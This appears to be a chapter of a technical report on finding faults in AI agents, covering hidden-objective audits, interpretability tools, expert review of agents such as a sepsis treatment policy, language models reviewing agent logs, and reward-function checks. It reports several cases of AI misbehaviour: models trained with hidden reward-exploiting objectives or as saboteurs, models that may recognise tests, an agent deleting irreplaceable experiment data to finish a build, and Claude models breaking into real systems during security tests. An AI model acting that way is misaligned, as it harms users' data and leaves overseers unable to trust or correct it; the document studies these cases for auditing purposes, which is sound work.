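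The autoencoder sometimes supplied the missing idea. For a model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's patterns prompted questions about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. Two tools that used only inputs and outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

All 56 models in the benchmark had something to find, so it does not measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three saboteurs and two harmless models. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either harmless model. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

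### The audit of a hidden objective

The best-known success for internal tools came in 2025, when Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting its reward and asked four teams to find that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams did. Those three had access to both the model's internals and its training data.

That result doesn't show which kind of access led the team to the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues credit this audit with the idea of training a model on documents that describe its behaviour. If the training data contains such documents, a team can find the objective by searching them for odd or repeated themes, without reading any activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator for the same task that combines chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, so a success using all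 three wouldn't show which one led to the objective either.

Internal tools can help with this model even when used alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, note that a simple strategy, looking for concepts that are active inside the network but absent from the conversation, works on it and on similar models. Narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave such concepts active.

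Separating the effects of the two kinds of access would take four groups: one with the internals, one with the data, one with both and one with neither. Each group would need several teams, because a single team might succeed through skill or luck. Even then, the result would apply to planted objectives. When an agent picks up a shortcut by accident, nobody has written documents describing it, though the training data may still contain the examples the agent learned it from.

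### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools for reading a model's internals on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that calls randomNum(10, 2), which returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The model had taken a shortcut, in this report's sense, by relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

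The researchers collected many such experiments and turned each into a claim that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. A strong language model then judged the claims, first from the conversation alone and then with one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its judgement. This held for two target models and for judges from three families of language model.

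The tools' outputs often included both the cue and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. For edits that did change the behaviour, its descriptions included a statement that the cue caused the behaviour in only 0.6 percent of cases. Looking for out-of-place concepts also fails here, because the cause is an ordinary part of the request, such as a parameter name.

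The judge could not edit the prompt, because that would have given it the answer. An engineer can, and a full investigation by edits costs one or two dollars. For errors that a prompt edit can expose, editing is therefore cheaper and more reliable than reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that internal tools are most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example when a model may have behaved well because it detected a test. Their experiment can't directly measure performance on those cases, but they consider failure on the easier ones a bad sign.

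### In defence of internal readings

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the test models were poor test cases. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando* that had no explanation training. The narrow training had damaged these models, which scored 86 percent of the original model's mark for general conversation and 47 percent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained models on the same rules with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that the success of tools that read a model's internals depends strongly on how researchers trained the test model.

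This weakens any general verdict against the logit lens, but it doesn't establish that the lens would outperform gradient attribution on healthier models. The relationship is only a correlation, and it reversed in one of the researchers' own experiments. They trained medical models with planted biases, and among those biased by the patient's sex, a related internal tool revealed less about the models that conversed better. Across all 163 of these models, investigators without internal tools did best when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). Karvonen and colleagues' findings suggest that planted flaws can also make internal tools look better than they are.

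Another reply is that a model's internals can reveal what its written reasoning omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning at predicting whether a model had used a planted hint, and probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses readings from successive layers to detect where the reasoning departs from the computation, and reports that the method carries over to other datasets and types of model. Engineers could use such tools to identify which written explanations to distrust. However, the tools must be trained on labelled examples, and planted hints are the easiest kind to label.

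Defenders also say that internal tools are for suggesting hypotheses for other methods to check. The autoencoder suggested one for the model that opposed AI regulation. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools weren't necessary in those cases, though they may have saved time.

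In a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025), Richard Ngo rejects ranking methods by score. He argues that great science produces new ways of describing the world, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. This is a fair reason to keep funding research into how networks work, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to choose a method this week, for whom the number of errors found is the right measure.

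### Language models that explain other agents

A language model can also explain the behavior of an agent that doesn't produce language. The engineer gives the model a record of the agent's states and actions and asks what went wrong. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues collected 91 failures by agents in two standard tasks, Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, and had three language models explain them. The models generally identified the immediate cause, such as a step into a hole or a loss of balance near the ground. Short prompts produced better explanations than prompts that included the full task documentation.

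These tasks are famous, so a model might describe common failures in Lunar Lander from memory instead of analyzing the record. The researchers therefore removed the name and reversed the order of the numbers that describe each state. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but were as good or better in other respects. Those from DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure. The drop in correctness is consistent with reliance on memory, but the unfamiliar format may also have made the record harder to interpret. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, although one of the researchers also reviewed them by hand.

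The wording of the question also matters. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, attached language models to an agent that adjusts electricity generation to follow German demand. They selected 20 wrong actions for each of three models and asked the model to explain why the agent had chosen them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. The models cited correct figures but presented the mistakes as caution about cost or as a way of smoothing demand.

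A "why" question presupposes a good reason, and Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try neutral wording. The language models may also have lacked the evidence to object. The researchers called an action wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner had rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The models saw a forecast, but not the actual change or the planner's ratings.

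In a second experiment, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps. This shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, but none of the 30 explanations from the three models flagged a problem. The agent's normal error was about 403 megawatts, so the shift may have been too small to notice. They did not compare the language models with a simple statistical alarm, which would have shown whether the shift was detectable.

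An engineer can at least avoid leading questions such as "Why did the robot drive at the door?", which encourage the model to defend the action. It would be better to give the model the observations and the available actions, ask which action the observations support, and only then reveal what the robot did. Raval and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between the chosen action and the next-best one, but have not tested whether it works.

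## Expert review of an agent's behaviour

A domain expert knows what a sound decision looks like, whether a person or a machine made it, but has no comparable standard for judging explanations. An intensive-care doctor can see that a patient who still needs drugs to keep up their blood pressure isn't ready to leave the unit, even if no reward function includes this criterion. The expert doesn't have to turn the standard for decisions into a formula, because judging one case is easier than writing a rule that covers every case.

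### Setting up a review

An expert who watches a few episodes and comments on them will probably notice something, but nobody can tell what the review is likely to have missed. A more careful review has four steps.

1. **Choose the episodes.** A random sample gives an estimate of how common faults are. A second set covers situations where a mistake would do the most harm. The expert should pick these, since a HIGHLIGHTS summary relies on the agent's own estimates of what matters. A third set covers moments where the expert would have acted differently from the agent. Only the random sample can give a failure rate, so the results need separate counts.
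2. **Judge before seeing the agent's reasons.** The expert sees the situation and the available actions, and writes down which are acceptable. Only then does the expert see what the agent did, and after that its explanation.
3. **Record every fault in the same form.** An entry gives the step, the agent's action, a better action, the evidence available at the time, the harm and the suspected cause.
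4. **Measure agreement.** At least two experts review some of the same episodes without consulting each other.

The third step needs a definition of a fault. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads away from any path that could still complete the task. The second condition guards against hindsight, so a delivery robot that enters a corridor just before a crowd unexpectedly fills it has not made an error. The third condition excludes harm that doesn't prevent the agent from completing the task, such as bumping into someone on the way to a successful delivery, so a safety review needs to record harm separately.

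*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a longer form of review for hospitals, modelled on the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. The review follows a case from the patient's condition and the input data, through the system's output and how the user interpreted it, to the consequence for the patient and the hospital's response. The extra length is worthwhile because a confusing display may have misled the user even though the model's output was correct.

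For the fourth step, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases where two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree if each kept the same totals of each verdict but assigned them to cases at random. Suppose two facilities managers review 100 episodes of the delivery robot. Both find fault with the same 6, each finds fault with 4 others, and both pass the remaining 86, so they agree on 92 percent. Each faults 10 percent of episodes, so they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 percent, by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.56. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely when reviewing records of language-model agents, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

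### After-Action Review for AI

The best-studied procedure of this kind is After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), named after the debriefings that soldiers hold after an exercise. AIhub reports that its developers turned to it after they let reviewers explore an agent however they liked and found that success rates varied widely between reviewers.

AAR/AI has seven steps, and the reviewer repeats some of them for each decision assessed. The reviewer identifies what happened, describes why it seems to have happened, and records what should change. For the robot, the reviewer might write that it passed the addressee and left the parcel at the last desk, that it seems to head for the end of the corridor, and that it needs training with more varied addresses. The suggested reason is a hypothesis, which an engineer can test by moving the address.

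In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) found that after-action review encouraged participants to consider the agent from a wide range of perspectives. Participants also said it helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent, but this is weak evidence by itself, since people praise explanations even when they don't help. Stronger evidence is that participants used the review, together with explanations of what the agent expected to happen, to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

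*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, a later experiment by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, compared people who followed the AAR/AI process with people who did not. The aim was for users who know the domain to locate an agent's faults, rather than just pass or fail it, so that they can decide when to rely on it. The AAR/AI group did significantly better on both precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that reviewers report). If an agent has ten faults and a reviewer reports eight faults, six of them real, precision is 75 percent and recall is 60 percent.

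A reviewer who is told to be thorough can raise recall by reporting everything that looks odd, but precision then usually falls. The procedure improved both, so it must have done more than make people report more. But the experiment varied the procedure, not the explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Checking the steps of a plan

It is often hard to say whether a strong agent's decision was wrong. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) avoid this difficulty by having people check the smaller steps that lead to a decision. This method works only for agents that plan.

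The agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game the researchers built with the StarCraft II engine. Every 30 seconds, each player can buy buildings that each produce one of three kinds of soldier: marines, banelings or immortals. The soldiers march along one of two lanes and attack the base at the far end, and the first player to destroy an enemy base wins. The agent looks two moves ahead. It considers 20 of its own moves against 10 of its opponent's, then 5 against 3 from each resulting state, for a total of about 3,000 predicted futures per decision. One learned component picks the moves to consider, another predicts the next state, and a third estimates the chance of winning.

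The resulting tree is a faithful explanation because the agent uses it to choose its move. The rule for choosing is sound, so a bad move must come from a mistake in one of the learned components. A person can look for that mistake without following the whole tree.

Three developers of the system and two designers of the agent spent about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions were unhelpful, since the agent gave nearly every move the same chance of winning. The group did better with moments just before that estimate fell sharply, and with moments where it varied a lot between moves. They found several predictions that the rules forbid:

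- A badly damaged base regained health.
- Enemy immortals appeared although the enemy had no building to produce them.
- Two moves that affected only the top lane led to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane.
- The agent's base fell, but the predicted game continued and the agent still had a chance of winning.

Such mistakes were not necessarily visible in the move the agent made, so someone who watched only the game could have missed them. However, the study had no comparison group, and the reviewers had built the game and the agent themselves. Nobody knows how many flaws they overlooked. Lam and colleagues warn that people may need a structured procedure to search trees of this size.

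### From one flaw to a general rule

The flaws were easy to describe, so a program could look for more of them. The group wrote a script that searched six lost games for predictions that a base's health would rise. In four of the games, the agent made this mistake shortly before losing.

A year later, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value*, turned the script into a general method by adapting CheckList, a way of testing language software. The reviewer writes a rule that the agent's predictions should never or hardly ever break, and a database search returns every violation. There are three kinds of rule:

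- **Static state rules** concern a single predicted state. There should be no immortals without a building that produces them.
- **Transition rules** compare a state with the one before it. A base should not gain health.
- **Symmetry rules** compare a prediction with its mirror image. If the top and bottom lanes change places in the input, they should change places in the prediction.

Some of the agent's developers tried this on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions.

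| Forbidden prediction | Violations |
|---|---|
| Enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 |
| Enemy's bottom base loses health when the agent has no buildings there | 6,311 |
| Agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 |
| Immortals without a building | 663 |
| Banelings without a building | 2 |

The last two rows help with diagnosis. The agent buys banelings more often than immortals, so the developers suspect that it has too little experience with immortals to have learned where they come from. Of the 663 violations, 611 occurred at the last decision before the agent lost.

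About a quarter of the predictions in this game broke the first rule, yet the agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against other agents. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how much a flaw matters. The rule counted any gain of more than 5 health points as a violation, and a base starts with 2,000, so some violations may have been too small to affect a decision. Correcting the predictions and checking whether the agent wins more often would test the flaw's effect directly, but neither study did this.

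The method also depends on the rules being right. Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but had never seen the game, wrote 126 rules in sessions of up to two hours. The researchers judged 98 of them sound. Another 12 usually hold, so a violation calls for a closer look. The other 16 were wrong, and an engineer who trusted them would have spent time repairing correct behaviour. About two thirds of the usable rules were new, including some the researchers had not thought of. The number of rules a student wrote was a poor guide to coverage. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly checks that numbers stayed within range, while another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the 15 types of violation.

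A checklist works only if people can read the agent's predictions. For the delivery robot, a rule might be that the battery never gains charge while the robot is driving. Reviewers can't apply such a rule if the robot makes no predictions, or makes them in an internal code it learned for itself, as the game-playing program MuZero does.

### Treating sepsis

The treatment of sepsis shows what expert review can do where mistakes can kill. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy trained on hospital records to recommend doses of both. It sorts patients into 750 groups by age, vital signs, laboratory results and similar data, and every four hours it chooses one of 25 dose combinations. The reward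 is 100 points if the patient is alive 90 days later and minus 100 if not.

Nobody could test the policy on patients, so its developers estimated its performance from what doctors had already done. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the estimate as an average of past patients' outcomes that gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. The problem, according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), is that doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons the records only partly capture.

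Suppose 800 mildly ill patients get no vasopressors and 40 of them die, while 200 severely ill patients get the drugs and 60 die, for an overall death rate of 10 percent. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the treatment of the first group, where 5 percent die. If severity is missing from the records, that policy appears to halve the death rate, although it would take the drugs away from the people who need them.

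Critics found signs of this problem in practice. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) cites work by the AI Clinician's developers and by Jeter and colleagues in which a policy of giving no drugs scored well against current practice when evaluated with the same methods researchers use to justify learned policies. Gottesman and colleagues had described policies that linked intensive treatment with death and so recommended less of it, in ways doctors rarely do.

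Ji and colleagues, one of whom is a physician, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The method includes a model that predicts how patients respond to treatment, which the researchers used to simulate patients' courses under the policy's advice. They looked for surprising cases, in which either the treatment was far more aggressive than doctors normally give or the simulated outcome was far better than the real one. They then read the simulated courses alongside the patients' medical notes.

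The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had cut back or stopped fluids and vasopressors, and were using drugs to remove fluid. The policy recommended restarting fluids and vasopressors at higher doses, which would probably have raised the risk of fluid in her lungs. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors.

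The second patient had collapsed, and doctors later found advanced lung cancer. He died, but in all five simulations he survived on restricted doses of fluids and vasopressors, which could have done little about the cancer. The model predicted survival every time, which is a reason to be suspicious of its predictions, although it would be unfair to blame the policy for missing a diagnosis that came later.

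Ji and colleagues point out that two patients prove nothing about the policy in general. They used the cases to decide what to count in the full data, and found three faults.

Simulated stays can end too early because the records cover at most 20 four-hour intervals of each stay, and the AI Clinician's method treats every longer stay as ending at the twentieth. If every patient really stayed for 30 intervals, one recorded interval in 20 would appear to end a stay. The model has no input for how long a patient has been there, so it would learn a 5 percent chance of leaving at every interval. About 23 percent of simulated patients would be gone after five intervals, when no real patient would have left.

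A rarely used treatment can look good by luck. In the first patient's group, the policy's chosen dose appeared only six times in the training records, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived, or 92 percent. Six out of six is a higher rate, but a treatment with a true survival rate of 61 percent would produce it one time in 20. The policy often recommended rarely used treatments. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 groups where doctors had most rarely chosen the policy's recommendation. In 99 of them, the usual treatment included no vasopressors, yet the policy recommended vasopressors in 87, and large doses in 49.

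Among patients who were discharged and survived, 4.9 percent in the training records had received vasopressors in their last interval, compared with 52.8 percent in the simulations. The records keep only the highest dose in each four-hour interval, so a patient who came off the drug early in the interval looks the same as one still taking it. The early cut-off probably adds to the problem.

A statistician without medical training could have calculated all these figures, but would have had little reason to compare drug doses at discharge. That question came from the physician's medical knowledge, much as the question in Tug of War came from knowledge of the rules. Ji and colleagues did not show that a corrected policy would treat patients better. They suspect that the model lacks important information, such as recent surgery, and that survival is the wrong aim for a patient who has moved to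 comfort care.

### Limits of expert judgement

Experts see few cases and can miss faults in the ones they see. If a fault occurs in one episode in 100 and the expert notices it half the time, a review of 50 random episodes has a 78 percent chance of missing it. Searching for surprising episodes, as Ji and colleagues did, makes experts more likely to find the faults that cause them, but a policy that was slightly wrong for every patient would not stand out.

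Experts may also defer to a machine that appears confident. An amateur who saw KataGo's confident estimates during the games it lost to the ring attack would probably have doubted their own reading of the board. "Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate" names three ways clinicians may respond to advice on sepsis, and a reviewer who simply trusts the advice is no longer checking it. Writing down a judgement before seeing the agent's choice helps, but the reviewer can still change it afterwards. Recording both answers would show how often reviewers switch to the agent's choice, and including some recommendations known to be wrong would show how often they switch when they shouldn't.

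When experts disagree, the cause may be a vague form, a careless reviewer or a question that the field has not settled. Rahman and colleagues had a third annotator resolve disagreements and discarded the few records that remained in dispute. That makes sense when building a software test, because the test needs definite answers. A review of a real agent should keep those records, because they show where there is no agreed standard for judging the agent.

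A good decision can also look wrong. The robot might take a long detour because it has learned that a corridor fills up after lunch, and a manager who has never noticed the crowd would mark this as a fault. With a simulator, an engineer can check which route is better by running both many times from the same situation. Lam and colleagues think that people can rarely judge a strong agent's decisions as a whole in a complex setting. In both Tug of War and sepsis treatment, the firmest findings were about predictions, such as that a base would heal or that a patient would go home on vasopressors. These predictions are wrong no matter how good the agent's choices are.

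The records cannot show who is right about the unusual doses, because six patients are too few to show whether a dose is better or worse. "The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare" recommends requiring more evidence for actions that are more immediate and irreversible, so a system that controls a drug pump would need more evidence than one that suggests ideas to a doctor.

### Language models as reviewers

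Language-model agents produce records that are too long and too numerous for people to read in full. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 of them from software engineering, computer use and biology, each with up to 200 steps, and had people mark the first mistake in each. The agent completed the task after that mistake in only 30.5 percent of runs. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly followed from earlier errors in reasoning or planning, so a reviewer who reports the most obvious mistake will often miss its cause.

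A benchmark can score a run as successful even when the agent caused serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The researchers asked six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8 percent on software runs and 32.3 percent on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the records got longer. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed, but each tended either to flag sound runs or to miss real failures. The human annotators had agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, so ambiguity in the task doesn't explain the low scores. More capable models have appeared since and may do better.

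Training on the task helped more than size did. Scout, a much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the human labels, located first mistakes better than all six. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, the success rate on a set of computer-use tasks rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. The success rate rose by about 2 points in software and about 3 in biology.

The layout of the record also affects how well reviewers find errors. *CodeTracer* (2026) organises an agent's log into a tree that a language model can navigate. Its reviewers found the relevant steps considerably better than reviewers given the raw log, but were still far from reliable. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system found 54.9 percent of the relevant steps, and 40.5 percent of the steps it reported were relevant. *RecordRoute* (2026) first locates the decisive step and then diagnoses the error from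 a selected part of the record, typically about a fifth of the text. Its joint accuracy was 8.18 percentage points higher than with diagnosis from the whole record, where the first error is mixed up with its consequences.

A search can also miss errors because it leaves out the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The search left out a set of records that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million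 that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small number, and the investigators already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude also read only the records selected by the first scan, so a harmful action that left none of the chosen signs would have gone unread in the other 98 percent.

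### Reviewing a developer's safety case

Experts can also review a developer's argument that its agents are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) is unlikely. Some of its claims are about capability, such as that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and others are about the models' aims, monitoring and safeguards. The report lists one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

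METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

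METR's verdict gives some reassurance that the models of July 2026 were not dangerous. However, METR based it on the models' limited capability and was not convinced that Anthropic could find a misaligned aim in a model. An argument from limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects to conduct future reviews on different terms.

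## Testing whether the reward function matches the intended objective

Engineers can test the reward function before they use any computing power on training, whereas an expert can't review an agent's behaviour until there is an agent to watch. The reward needs its own test because even a perfect explanation of the agent won't expose a mistake in the reward function, as the robot that lifts and drops one parcel shows.

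The usual test is to train an agent on the reward function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It can make a good reward function look bad if training fails to find a good policy. It can also miss a fault. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

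### Ranking episodes by hand

People can often say which of two episodes is better even when they couldn't give either one a score. An engineer can therefore write down a few episodes, rank them by return, and compare that ranking with an expert's. Suppose a reward function gives a robot 1 point for every metre it drives and takes away 5 for a crash. Driving 100 metres with one crash earns 95 points, and driving 50 metres safely earns 50. If the expert prefers the shorter, safe drive, the comparison has revealed a fault in the reward function before any training.

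The mistake arises because the crash penalty offsets the reward for only five metres of driving. Raising the penalty to 51 would put these two episodes in the right order (49 against 50), but a 200-metre drive with a crash would still earn 149.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested reward functions from published research on self-driving cars by comparing the returns for a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed the higher return.

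A reward function can pass that check and still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measure the tolerance with an indifference point, the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a trip is 100 metres long, each metre earns 1 point and a crash deducts 150. A successful trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns 50 − 150 = −100, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when p, the probability of a successful trip, is 0.5. That means one successful trip for every crash, or 150 metres of driving per crash. At 1 point per metre, the penalty always equals this break-even distance in metres, provided that a crash halfway scores below staying parked. A designer who wants at least 100 kilometres between crashes therefore needs a penalty of 100,000.

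None of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A heavy penalty may teach the agent never to move, because an agent that drives badly at first does best by staying still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final reward expresses the right trade-off.

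The paper lists eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four in the table below means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning. The examples apply the checks to the delivery robot and include extra reward terms its designers might add.

| Check | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour a way of behaving instead of a result? | A bonus for staying in marked lanes discourages the robot from steering around a person |
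| Does it rank episodes differently from people? | Lifting and dropping one parcel earns about 411 points, and fetching new parcels earns about 25 |
| Does it accept too much risk? | One delivery makes up for ten collisions |
| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | The robot never returns to the mailroom |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | Blocking a fire exit costs nothing |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Penalties for battery use and for distance both punish a detour |
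| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | They adjusted the collision penalty until one trained robot looked good |
| Is the description incomplete? | Nobody recorded the discount factor |

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed rewarded particular behaviours, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. This risks fitting the reward to one training program and length of training, and the same reward may have other effects elsewhere. To check a suspected loophole, they recommend taking an episode with the odd behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two episodes.

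These checks need only arithmetic, but someone has to think of the right episodes to check. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes working out by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour as impractical in a setting as complex as driving. It suggests that automatic checks could build on existing programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

### Measuring agreement with an expert

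With more than a few episodes, it helps to have a single number for how well the reward's ranking matches the expert's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which adapts a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the expert. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

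In the paper's example, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though a sensible person would rank it below. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

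The one wrong pair would put a car that crashes on every tenth trip on the road, even though the overall agreement sounds fairly good. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake, so an engineer should read the list of disagreements along with it.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing episodes that show clearly different behaviour, which they obtained from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 such episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200. A larger task will probably need more than 12 episodes.

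The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for that grid world. Participants chose the function that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they had only the reward functions and a ranked set of episodes, 93 percent when they also had the coefficient, and 95 percent when they had a chart of the disagreements as well. But the researchers calculated the ranking from the score they later used to judge the agents, so it had none of the inconsistencies or oversights of a human expert's ranking.

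In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners had the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward for the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander. The expert's preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Agents trained on rewards from the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for the five who saw only the returns.

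The difference is based on very few people. The control group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

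### Rewards that differ only on paper

A designer who already has a trusted reward function can compare a new one with it directly. Comparing the rewards step by step doesn't work, because two reward functions can look different and still favour the same policies. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same. Clipping large rewards, however, can change which policy is best. Reward clipping is one of the faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to plant in test agents, in a grid world where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1. If clipping limits every reward to 1, two small treasures are worth more than a large one.

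Another harmless change is potential shaping, which designers use to give an agent hints during training. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

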